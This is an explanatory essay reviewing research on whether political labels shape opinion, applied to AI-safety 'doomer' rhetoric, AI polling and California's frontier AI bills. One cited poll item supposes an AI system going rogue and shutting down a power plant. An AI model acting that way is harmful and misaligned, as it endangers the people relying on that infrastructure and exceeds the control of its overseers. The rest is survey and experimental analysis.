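In *Viewed from Different Engels?*, Ozer, Sullivan and Van (2022) first measured how people feel about the word "socialism". In the summer of 2019 they surveyed 800 people who matched the American census on basic characteristics. Each respondent rated socialism and capitalism, and the researchers subtracted the capitalism rating from the socialism rating, giving a score from -6 (strong preference for capitalism) to 6 (strong preference for socialism).

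Respondents then named the countries that came to mind as socialist. Those most hostile to socialism named about 1.3 more American adversaries, such as Russia, Cuba and North Korea, than those friendliest to it, who named slightly more countries like Sweden and Denmark. Respondents also rated Russia, Venezuela and North Korea from -1 (very socialist) to 1 (very capitalist). The strongest critics of socialism gave the three an average of -0.71, while its strongest admirers gave them 0.16, slightly on the capitalist side. Critics applied the word to countries they already disliked, and admirers applied it to countries they already admired.

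The same respondents also rated their support for Social Security, welfare and free college on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen group read that these policies were popular in many socialist countries, and the rest read that they were popular in many capitalist countries. Average support differed by 0.03 points between the groups, and the margin of error rules out the socialist label lowering support by much more than a fifth of a point. People who disliked socialism did support the policies less. The researchers estimated that someone at the hostile end would score about 4, the neutral midpoint, compared with 5.3 for someone who felt the same about both systems. But hostile respondents scored about the same whichever version they read, so the label did not change their opinions.

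Ozer and colleagues acknowledged that telling people a policy is popular in socialist countries is a mild attack, and they tested a harsher one on 530 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read an invented news article criticizing the 2020 stimulus bill that Congress passed in response to Covid-19. One version blamed the bill's faults on socialism, and an otherwise identical version blamed them on capitalism. Among people who liked socialism, an estimated 18% thought the article portrayed socialism fairly, while 82% thought it portrayed capitalism fairly. Among people who disliked socialism, the estimates were 50% and 33%.

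Approval hardly changed, however. Respondents' party predicted it much better than the wording did, and Republicans were about 21% more supportive than Democrats.

The stimulus experiment is weaker evidence than the survey of 800. Its approval questions were about the government's response to the coronavirus, not about the bill, and Trump was president at the time. A Republican could easily have thought the bill socialist and still approved of Trump's response. Neither experiment had a group that saw no label. The researchers expected "capitalist" to provide the sharpest contrast, but if both words put some people off, that shared effect would cancel out in the comparison.

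They also tested policies only, so Spanberger could still be right about candidates.

### Where a different word does change answers

The best-known case on the other side is "welfare". In the 1980s the General Social Survey, which interviews American adults, began asking some respondents whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on "welfare", and others the same question about "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith, the survey's director, reported in 1987 that the share answering "too little" was nearly 40 percentage points higher for "assistance to the poor". Few wording effects in survey research are as large, and this one has recurred for decades.

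"Global warming" and "climate change" are a milder example. In a 2011 study, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether it was happening, using one term or the other. Only 44% of Republicans thought global warming was happening, but 60% thought climate change was. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87% for both terms.

In 2013 Gregory Huber and Celia Paris showed that people associate "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" with different programs, and that the second phrase makes them think more of programs such as soup kitchens and homeless shelters. Part of the 40-point gap therefore reflects opinions about different kinds of spending. The word "welfare" also brings particular people to mind. Martin Gilens argued in *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999) that white Americans' hostility to welfare came largely from a belief that most recipients were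 Black and not trying hard enough to find work.

The two versions of the climate question also differed in more than name. One described the world's temperature as "going up" and the other as "changing", so a Republican who had noticed some odd weather but no warming could, without contradiction, say no to the first and yes to the second. Danielle Goldwert and her colleagues later tested ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "global boiling", on about 6,000 people in 63 countries and found no effect on their willingness to act. The term may affect whether some people believe in the problem but not what they would do about it.

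Ozer and colleagues' respondents, in contrast, already knew what Social Security was, so they could ignore the word "socialist" or deny that it applied. A label seems to change support mainly when it supplies much of what people know about a policy. Most voters know very little about what a bill on frontier AI models would require, so in this respect such bills are more like "welfare" than Social Security. A senator with a staff summary of the bill can more easily ignore the label.

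Party names can sway even people who have the details of a policy. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported in 2003 that liberal and conservative students who read about a generous or a harsh welfare program tended to back whichever one he told them their own party supported, even when it went against their ideology. It is much easier to dispute the claim that Social Security is socialist than the news that your own party's leaders support a policy. This is a reason to expect partisan cues to matter more than movement labels such as "doomer", at least until a label becomes attached to a party.

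### Labels for people

Campaigners have long found that many people like their cause but dislike them. Nadia Bashir, then a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and four colleagues studied this problem in *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013). In a pilot study described in Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?*, 228 Americans listed the traits of typical activists. They called feminists "man-hating" and "unhygienic", and environmentalists "tree-huggers" and "hippies". In another pilot study, 62 undergraduates were less interested in befriending activists who staged protest rallies than those who raised money or organized social events.

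The main studies tested whether the stereotype also harms the cause. In one, 140 Americans read an article on climate change and the need for sustainable living. The researchers told a third of them that the writer held rallies outside chemical research laboratories, and another third that he organized social events to raise money for local environmental groups. The remaining third learned nothing about any activism by the writer. Readers told about the rallies, which fit the stereotype of an activist, were less motivated to recycle or take other green steps than readers in either of the other groups.

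The researchers traced this partly to the negative traits that readers saw in the writer and partly to readers not wanting to associate with him (Jarrett, 2014, *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*). In another of the studies, undergraduates read an article about the unfair obstacles that women face. Those who thought a typical feminist had written it were less inclined to act for women's rights than those who thought the writer was an atypical feminist.

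These results suggest how "doomer" could deter people who agree that AI is dangerous. But the sample was small, with 140 people in three groups, and the researchers measured intentions minutes after the reading, not whether people recycled. They also varied the writer's actions rather than the label applied to him, and readers would learn much more about him from his holding rallies outside laboratories than from a one-word insult.

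More recent experiments on activist scientists found a clearer difference between how people judged the scientists and how they judged what the scientists said. In the first of two studies in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, participants rated activist scientists as slightly less competent and slightly more hypocritical than other scientists, but agreed with their comments just as much. In the second, readers also found disruptive activists' research findings less credible and trusted their whole field less, with medium-sized effects. So protest might lower a researcher's standing without making people less likely to agree with him, but it is riskier when people have to take his findings on trust. People have to do that with many claims about advanced AI, because few voters or legislators can check them.

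Activists also stereotype other people. In the research in *Friends or foes?*, activists in student, environmental and anti-nuclear campaigns took a negative view of people who stayed out of their movements, especially those who denied any moral duty to join. In one study they believed the general public had selfish motives. This resembles the devil shift, except that the targets were bystanders. Activists who think this badly of people who haven't joined will probably find it harder to recruit them.

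Politicians use labels against candidates more than against activists. Republicans since Ronald Reagan have worked to make "liberal" an insult, and Democratic candidates came to avoid the word. A 2016 study by the political scientist Jacob Neiheisel examined anti-liberal campaign rhetoric and how Democratic candidates fared. Ozer and colleagues cite it as evidence that the attacks mostly failed to change what people called themselves or how they voted. Democrats may have avoided the word because they believed the attacks worked, in which case the attacks influenced politicians but not voters.

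"Socialist" might be more damaging to a candidate than "liberal". In a Gallup poll in early 2020, 45% of Americans said they would vote for a well-qualified socialist nominated by their party for president, fewer than would vote for an atheist or a Muslim. Voters respond differently to actual candidates, though. New York City elected Zohran Mamdani, a self-described democratic socialist, as mayor in November 2025 after Trump had repeatedly called him a communist. The city is heavily Democratic, and by then Democrats rated socialism more favorably than capitalism in Gallup polls, so his win is weak evidence of how the label would affect a candidate in a swing district in Virginia.

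In Europe, the debate is about whether calling a party "far right" or "extremist" reduces its support. Joost van Spanje and Rachid Azrout concluded in a 2019 article that a party loses electoral support when news coverage stigmatizes it. Germany's recent experience is less encouraging for people who use such labels. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency classified the Alternative for Germany (AfD) as a confirmed right-wing extremist organization, then suspended the classification within days because the party had gone to court. The AfD had won 20.8% of the vote in February, and by the end of the year it was polling at around 25% or more. It might have done even better without the classification, but there is no way to know. Many of its supporters had probably heard the word "extremist" so often that the official classification told them nothing new.

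### Calling a claim a conspiracy theory

Labels can also apply to claims. "Conspiracy theory" is perhaps the closest match for "doomer" as a way to dismiss a warning. Several scholars had assumed that the label discredits an idea regardless of the evidence, and Wood (2016) tested this assumption twice in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*.

He first asked 150 Americans to rate how likely various claims were, from 1 to 5. Some were speculative, such as official cover-ups of terrorism, and others were true, such as the government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. He called the claims "conspiracy theories" for 67 people and "ideas" for the other 83. The speculative claims averaged 2.46 under both labels. The true ones averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

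Since respondents may already have had firm views on mind control, he then invented a scandal in Canada, a country whose politics few Americans follow. He showed 802 people a news article on allegations that the governing party had spent public money on its reelection campaign. Its headline mentioned either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". On a seven-point scale, readers' belief in the allegations averaged 4.81 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second. The sample was large enough for an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect. People inclined to believe in conspiracies reacted no differently from skeptics.

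A later survey of 1,000 Americans about the assassination of John F. Kennedy suggests that tone matters. With no label, 48% strongly believed that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone, compared with 51% when the statement called the "conspiracy theory" justified and 30% when it dismissed an "unjustified belief" as "just another conspiracy theory". But the last version also reversed the question, so people who doubted the official story had to disagree with the statement instead of agreeing. Some of the drop may come from respondents' tendency to agree with whatever they read. The word "unjustified" could also have lowered the figure without the label.

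Karen Douglas, a psychologist at the University of Kent, and her colleagues argued that people may call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe, rather than the reverse. PsyPost (2022) reported that they ran four studies to explore this. If "doomer" works the same way, it mostly reflects a judgment that the speaker and his audience had already made. A count of how often a bill's opponents used the word would then show how unpopular the bill's supporters were, but not that the word had made them unpopular.

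Wood also suggested that the label could make believers look bad without making the theory less believable, because films often make conspiracies look exciting but usually make conspiracy theorists look paranoid. He added that his respondents were anonymous. People speaking in front of friends might well reject an idea with that label for fear of looking like cranks, and so might senators, who speak in public.

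### Names that put off their own members

People can also reject a label meant to include them. "Latinx" spread in American universities, companies and progressive organizations as a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 47% of Hispanic adults had heard of the term, about twice the share in 2019, but only 4% used it for themselves. Three-quarters of those who had heard of it thought people should not use it for the Hispanic population.

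In a 2024 working paper, Marcel Roman and Amanda Sahar d'Urso found experimentally that Latinos were less likely to support a politician who used "Latinx". The reaction was concentrated among those with negative views of gay and transgender people. In a 2021 Bendixen & Amandi poll, 30% of Hispanic voters said they would be less likely to support a politician or organization that used the word, but that figure is probably too high because people are poor judges of what changes their minds.

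Politicians who say "Latinx" mean it as a courtesy, but some of the people they address take it as evidence about who else is in the coalition, and like the coalition less as a result. The AI safety camp could have the same problem with a name it chooses for itself, if the name sounds to a union official or a pastor like something from a research laboratory. People given a hostile label can at least unite in resenting it.

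### Wrong pictures of the other side

Labels such as "Democrat" and "Republican" are useful partly because people think they know who belongs to each party. A March 2015 survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017), found that these beliefs are often very wrong. On average, respondents guessed that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (about 6% were), that 39% of Democrats belonged to a union (10.5% did) and that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year (2.2% did).

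Ahler and Sood calculated the error for each group by dividing the gap between the guess and the true share by the true share. The average overestimate for eight groups was 342%. Rich Republicans account for well over half of the combined error, because the guess of 38% is more than 17 times the real share. The average for the other seven groups is about 157%. Guesses about the shares of Republicans who are Southerners or evangelicals were fairly close.

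People misjudged their own party too, though less badly than the other one. Those who followed politics most closely made the largest errors on seven of the eight groups. Ahler and Sood suspect that the news media spread the stereotypes, but had no direct evidence. They did rule out some simpler explanations. Paying respondents extra for accurate answers did not make their answers more accurate, so people were not just venting. Telling them each group's share of the whole population did not help either.

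These errors seem to make people like the other party less. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 1,036 and 821 participants, Ahler and Sood gave some people the true figures for the opposing party. Those people were 6.6 percentage points less likely than a control group to place a typical opponent at the extreme end of policy scales, and felt about 6 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. Their answers to questions such as how they would feel about a relative marrying an opponent improved by only 2.5 points. Asking people to put a number on their guesses seemed to have some of the same effect, perhaps because it made them notice how implausible the guesses were.

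The participants remembered the correct figures at the end of the survey, but Ahler and Sood did not test them again weeks later. In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) give good reasons to doubt that such corrections last. They followed 9,810 people over time and found that the same person's picture of the other party varied a lot from one interview to the next. A belief that unstable is unlikely to be a major cause of hostility. They estimated that, for many people, ordinary variation would outweigh the effect of a correction within a month.

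They also pooled 67 statistical tests from earlier research and judged the evidence for corrections weak. In new experiments with 2,846 Americans, they changed people's beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. This had no consistent effect on animosity, support for partisan violence or support for breaking democratic rules.

Explaining who the "doomers" really are would therefore probably do little for their reputation, and so would a campaign to show the safety camp that most accelerationists are ordinary engineers. But if people's beliefs about a group change this easily, a hostile label's effect on those beliefs may also fade quickly unless someone keeps repeating the label.

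### From survey answers to votes

In nearly all of these experiments, people encounter a label once and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas real campaigns repeat their labels for years. Ozer and colleagues suspected that constant messages tying "socialism" to a policy or politician might eventually wear down resistance that one article could not. If so, the experiments underestimate the effects of labels.

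These experiments may also overestimate the effect of labels, because participants hear no opposing arguments. The political scientist William Riker complained in 1995 that experimenters did not let their subjects hear politicians debate. Earlier studies had reduced people's support for violence and undemocratic tactics by a quarter or more by telling them that their opponents supported such things less than they imagined. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that this reduction was not robust, which shows how much the lack of opposing arguments matters.

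*Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (2022), his working paper on the same experiment, describes a survey of 1,384 Democrats and Republicans in July 2022. Some received the correction with a warning that polls are unreliable, and others received it with information that put the opposing party in a worse light. He found that corrections did not work once people had competing information. He tested a flattering message, but competing information could also stop an insult from working. People who hear "doomer" from David Sacks may also hear Dario Amodei object to it, and an experiment that presents only the insult leaves out that objection.

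The participants are also usually members of the public. Legislators know more than the public does, and face donors, party leaders and journalists. In at least one experiment on legislators, *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023), correcting their misperceptions of the other party reduced their support for undemocratic practices. That result differs from what Dias and colleagues found among the public, so we can't assume that politicians react to messages about groups the way their voters do. But the experiment was about opponents' attitudes to democracy, and it did not test whether hearing an insulting name for a bill's backers affects support for the bill.

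Across these studies, a word or a short description was enough to bring out people's strong feelings about groups. Those feelings had much less effect on support for policies that people already understood, such as Social Security. They had more effect when the policy was vague, as with "welfare", and when supporting a cause meant acting like its unpopular advocates, as in Bashir's research. Both conditions apply to co-sponsoring an AI bill, because few people outside the field know what such a bill would do, and a co-sponsor's name appears in public next to those of its other supporters. Associating with "doomers" might therefore hurt members of Congress more than one would expect from an anonymous survey about AI regulation.

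## Experiments and polls on AI messages

None of those experiments was about AI. Experiments on AI have mostly varied what people read about the technology rather than about its critics. They can still test one of the most common reasons for refusing to work with "doomers", which is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

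Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

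Participants in the first experiment then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up several things, so in the third experiment they asked separately what AI was capable of, what was likely to happen within ten years, and how big the impact would be if it did.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Impact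 ratings did not fall in the larger third experiment, but it included only Americans, so it can't rule out a real effect among the Britons in the second. Still, people in the second experiment also rated present harms as somewhat more likely after reading about extinction, so the drop in impact was probably noise.

People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even when they had just read about extinction. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public discussion of the two "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

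However, a person can rate two dangers nine out of ten, while ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this distinction. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a distraction effect on individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

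The argument about institutions also has weak points, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses it step by step. One step is that talk of extinction produced hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT produced the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. The argument is stronger when applied to technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves, and to warnings that concern only imaginary future systems and play down present harms.

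Campaigners against biased software therefore have little reason to fear that signing a statement with doomers will make the public care less about bias. They have more reason to worry that the two causes will compete for a ministry's time. The British government dropped bias from its AI institute's agenda, though the politics of "woke AI" may explain that better than anything doomers said.

### Quotations without names

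*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group concerned with marriage and family life. The survey used a national sample and samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Respondents read quotations about AI in random order and said whether they agreed. The quotations were anonymous, whereas voters usually know who is speaking when they hear a message about AI.

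Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Hawley that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Agreement was lower for Sam Altman's prediction that faster scientific progress would greatly improve people's lives (38%), David Sacks's call to clear away red tape and build the most AI infrastructure (35%), and Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation (32%).

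Toscano and Stone's conclusion that Americans are skeptical of accelerationism is a little strong. Between 37% and 44% of respondents took neither side on the quotations from Altman, Sacks and Andreessen. Only 18% disagreed with Altman and 21% with Sacks, so both had more supporters than opponents. Andreessen had about as many supporters as opponents, with 31% against him. The pope's quotation was also the easiest to agree with, because hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, and an AI investor could endorse it without changing any plans.

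Respondents did not see the word "accelerationist", and Republican respondents could not tell that one of the speakers worked for Trump. The responses therefore show how appealing each message is before labels and party loyalties influence people's views.

The survey also included a randomized test of candidates' positions. Each respondent heard about either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district and one of three policies the candidate might support: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

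Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, particularly with their own party's voters. Republican voters nationwide were roughly neutral about preemption, but in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who backed it lost support among voters of both parties. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters preferred Republicans who backed it. Supporting faster permits hurt Democrats with their own voters and made little difference to Republicans.

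Random assignment makes the comparisons between positions fair, but Toscano and Stone advise taking the reported shifts in votes "with a grain of salt". Real candidates also have opponents, parties and positions on inflation and immigration.

The institute had publicly warned against preemption several times, and in 2025 it ran three polls on the subject. Toscano, who directs its Family First Technology Initiative, and Stone say they worked to keep the questions neutral, and they report that some respondents accused them of favoring the AI industry. The questions look reasonably fair, but Toscano and Stone are less careful in their conclusion. They write that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners" for politicians, even though Republican voters in Democratic states liked preemption.

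### Which warnings move people

Campaigners who want AI regulated have run their own message tests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. The four work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they are sympathetic to the fear that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

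Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality and mental health did worse. Extinction came last overall and was last or second-to-last in most groups of respondents, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about an event unconnected to their experience. They also note that Google users rarely searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

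This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that extinction messages fail. The test had no group that read nothing, so even the message in last place might persuade more people than no message would. The test also didn't measure whether anyone acted. In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

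A British trial did measure action, and jobs scored much lower in it. Social Change Lab, which had proposed such experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, published the trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Jobs may have come first in the American test because it had no environmental message.

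The post argues for the same strategy, and at least one of its other figures may be unreliable. It says that public concern about losing control of AI fell by almost half in two years in the Seismic Foundation's polling, but Trippenbach and colleagues, citing the same polling, describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

Longer arguments about extinction can persuade people who know little about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20%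 lowered it. The attendees chose to come and there was no comparison group, so the results are weak evidence of how the public would respond. They do suggest that warnings of extinction persuade people more when argued at length than when reduced to a slogan.

Details also seem to help. Toscano and Stone asked when the law should punish AI companies with major fines. About 70% of respondents supported this if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. The power plant case, which is close to what the safety camp fears, got about as much support as the case involving a teenager.

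Warnings about present harms can also increase support for the doomers' policy. In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Among people who had not read about the deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a stop, so the people accelerationists would call "decels" were more common in the accelerationists' own party.

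### Why AI had not divided voters by party

American politicians had said little to these voters before 2025. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024, just before the American election, they ran an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either a statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. One version promised new jobs and support for AI, another warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined parts of both.

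In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The warning raised that share by 6.7 points, the balanced statement raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could also choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition to sign on Change.org. About 45% of the control group were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement reduced this share by 3 points and the balanced statement by 3.5, while the warning had no significant effect. Only about 3% of all participants signed a petition. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

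The statements mostly changed the minds of people who had started with the opposite view. Battiston and colleagues found that polarization fell, as measured by how many people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. They think this explains why populist parties had avoided the subject. A politician who wants to divide voters would find them gathering in the middle, and nobody yet knows who will win or lose from AI.

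The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is true of two of the three statements. The warning didn't reduce willingness to sign, so a politician campaigning against AI would have lost nothing by it and gained little. When the researchers contacted 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences. The politician was invented, so the experiment couldn't test reactions to a leader participants already loved or hated.

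"Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI", however, found that people's beliefs about AI's economic effects lined up with their existing political preferences. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues published the study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, and Dolan (2026) describes it in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. An earlier version, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, gives the sample as 6,056 Americans and Canadians. The team asked what AI would do to prices, product quality, wages and hiring, then used a statistical method to sort people into four groups by their patterns of answers. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred education and retraining. Borwein and her colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit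 this division.

Dolan presents this as a warning about the future, but the data are older than Battiston and colleagues'. One of the researchers wrote on a Caltech web page that the team ran its survey in November 2023. A single survey can show that opinions about AI match opinions about other subjects, but not that they are becoming more partisan. The two studies are compatible. Voters' opinions about AI may match their other opinions without yet causing a partisan fight, because no leader has told them which side is theirs.

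More recent evidence suggests that ideology has mattered little so far. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in their aim (safety or innovation), who would be in charge (governments or companies), and whether the rules would be national or international. They chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, a gap about four times as large as the gaps on the other two features. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it fell just short of statistical significance.

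People's choices did not depend on whether they were on the left or the right, but they depended considerably on how risky people thought AI was. The proposals named no sponsors, so the result describes opinions before people learn which politicians or movements support each plan.

### The parties in 2026

Polls from 2026 show that Americans in both parties have become more negative about AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and only 9% said it does more good. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found almost no difference between the parties on the same question.

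The parties differ more on regulation, although majorities of both want more of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on interviews with 1,320 adults in June and July, in which 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Republican figure was up from 53% in the spring. The center gave conflicting spring figures for independents, 72% in its announcement and 61% in its full tables, but it had interviewed only about 160 of them.

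Republicans' views of data centers changed much more. Their opposition to new ones in their area rose from 39% in the spring to 54% by the summer, while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Most respondents answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the shift. The Trump administration was promoting data centers throughout these months, which suggests that partisan cues don't always outweigh worries about electricity bills.

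Partisan differences do show up when a question mentions politicians or the government. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, on the spring survey, also reported whether respondents thought Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest on any issue in the survey, but still more than twice the gap on whether government had done too little.

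| Question | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Opposes new data centers nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 69% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring 2026 | 73% | 8% |

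Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI now seems to depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become the more doubtful party. That month, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively (The Next Web, 2026). Because the party that most favors regulation has the least faith in the people who would carry it out, it is harder to turn broad agreement in polls into support for a particular federal bill.

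Opinions of AI companies may also be dividing by party. In the Axios Harris Poll, Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable views of them and Republicans had grown more positive (Washington Times, 2026). Gallup, however, found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. Both polls may be right, because Republicans can think well of a company such as Nvidia and still distrust an employer who uses its chips to replace them.

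### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies the labels "doomer", "accelerationist" or "AI safety advocate". Researchers have instead varied frames, including headlines, politicians' statements and candidates' positions. For example, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied whether 2,142 Americans read about AI's environmental effects in positive or negative terms.

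The closest experiment to a test of these labels is a trial about identity. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a registry entry from Villanova University, describes a plan to ask 600 to 800 people to think about their economic group, their cultural group or neither. Participants then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI, and say which policies they support. The trial was due to end on November 1, 2026. The entry, last updated in September, still lists it as in development and gives no results. The trial could show whether thinking of themselves as workers or as members of a cultural group changes what people want done about AI, but not what happens when someone calls a bill's supporters doomers.

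A direct test of the labels would give all participants the same short description of a bill, such as one requiring companies to test their strongest models for catastrophic risks and report the results. It would randomly describe the bill's supporters as "AI doomers", "AI safety advocates" or "people worried about AI", or not describe them at all. Another part of the experiment would describe the opponents as "accelerationists" or "people who want AI developed faster". Half of the participants would also learn the sponsor's party, and some would read an objection to the label.

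The test should measure more than support for the bill, for example by asking participants whether they would want their own representative to co-sponsor it and whether they would sign a public petition that showed their name beside those of other supporters. Giving some participants a fuller summary of the bill would help show whether the label matters because people lack information about the bill or because they fear being associated with its other supporters. If they fear the association, the label should also affect co-sponsorship and public signatures more than private approval. The researchers would also have to ask what participants think "doomer" means, because many may never have heard it applied to AI.

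The experiment would need to be large. If about half of the public supports the bill, researchers need roughly 1,570 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, and roughly 4,360 to detect a change of three points. Testing whether a party cue changes the label's effect would take several times as many people. Wang's trial and most of the other studies above could not have detected effects this small in every subgroup.

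The hardest part of an experiment on these labels would be recruiting the people who vote on bills, though local officials are probably easier to reach than members of Congress. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, and found that the two groups had systematically different beliefs about how AI affects companies, consumers and workers. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Legislators mostly come from that group, so an experiment on the general public could misjudge how much a label affects them.

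## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier AI models, SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Opponents of SB 1047 spent the summer of 2024 calling its backers doomers and effective altruists, but there is little evidence in the voting records, the veto message or the text of SB 53 that these labels caused the bill to fail.

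### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. No such model existed in mid-2024. The strongest models at that time had used roughly a tenth of that computation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis that legislators received before a committee vote.

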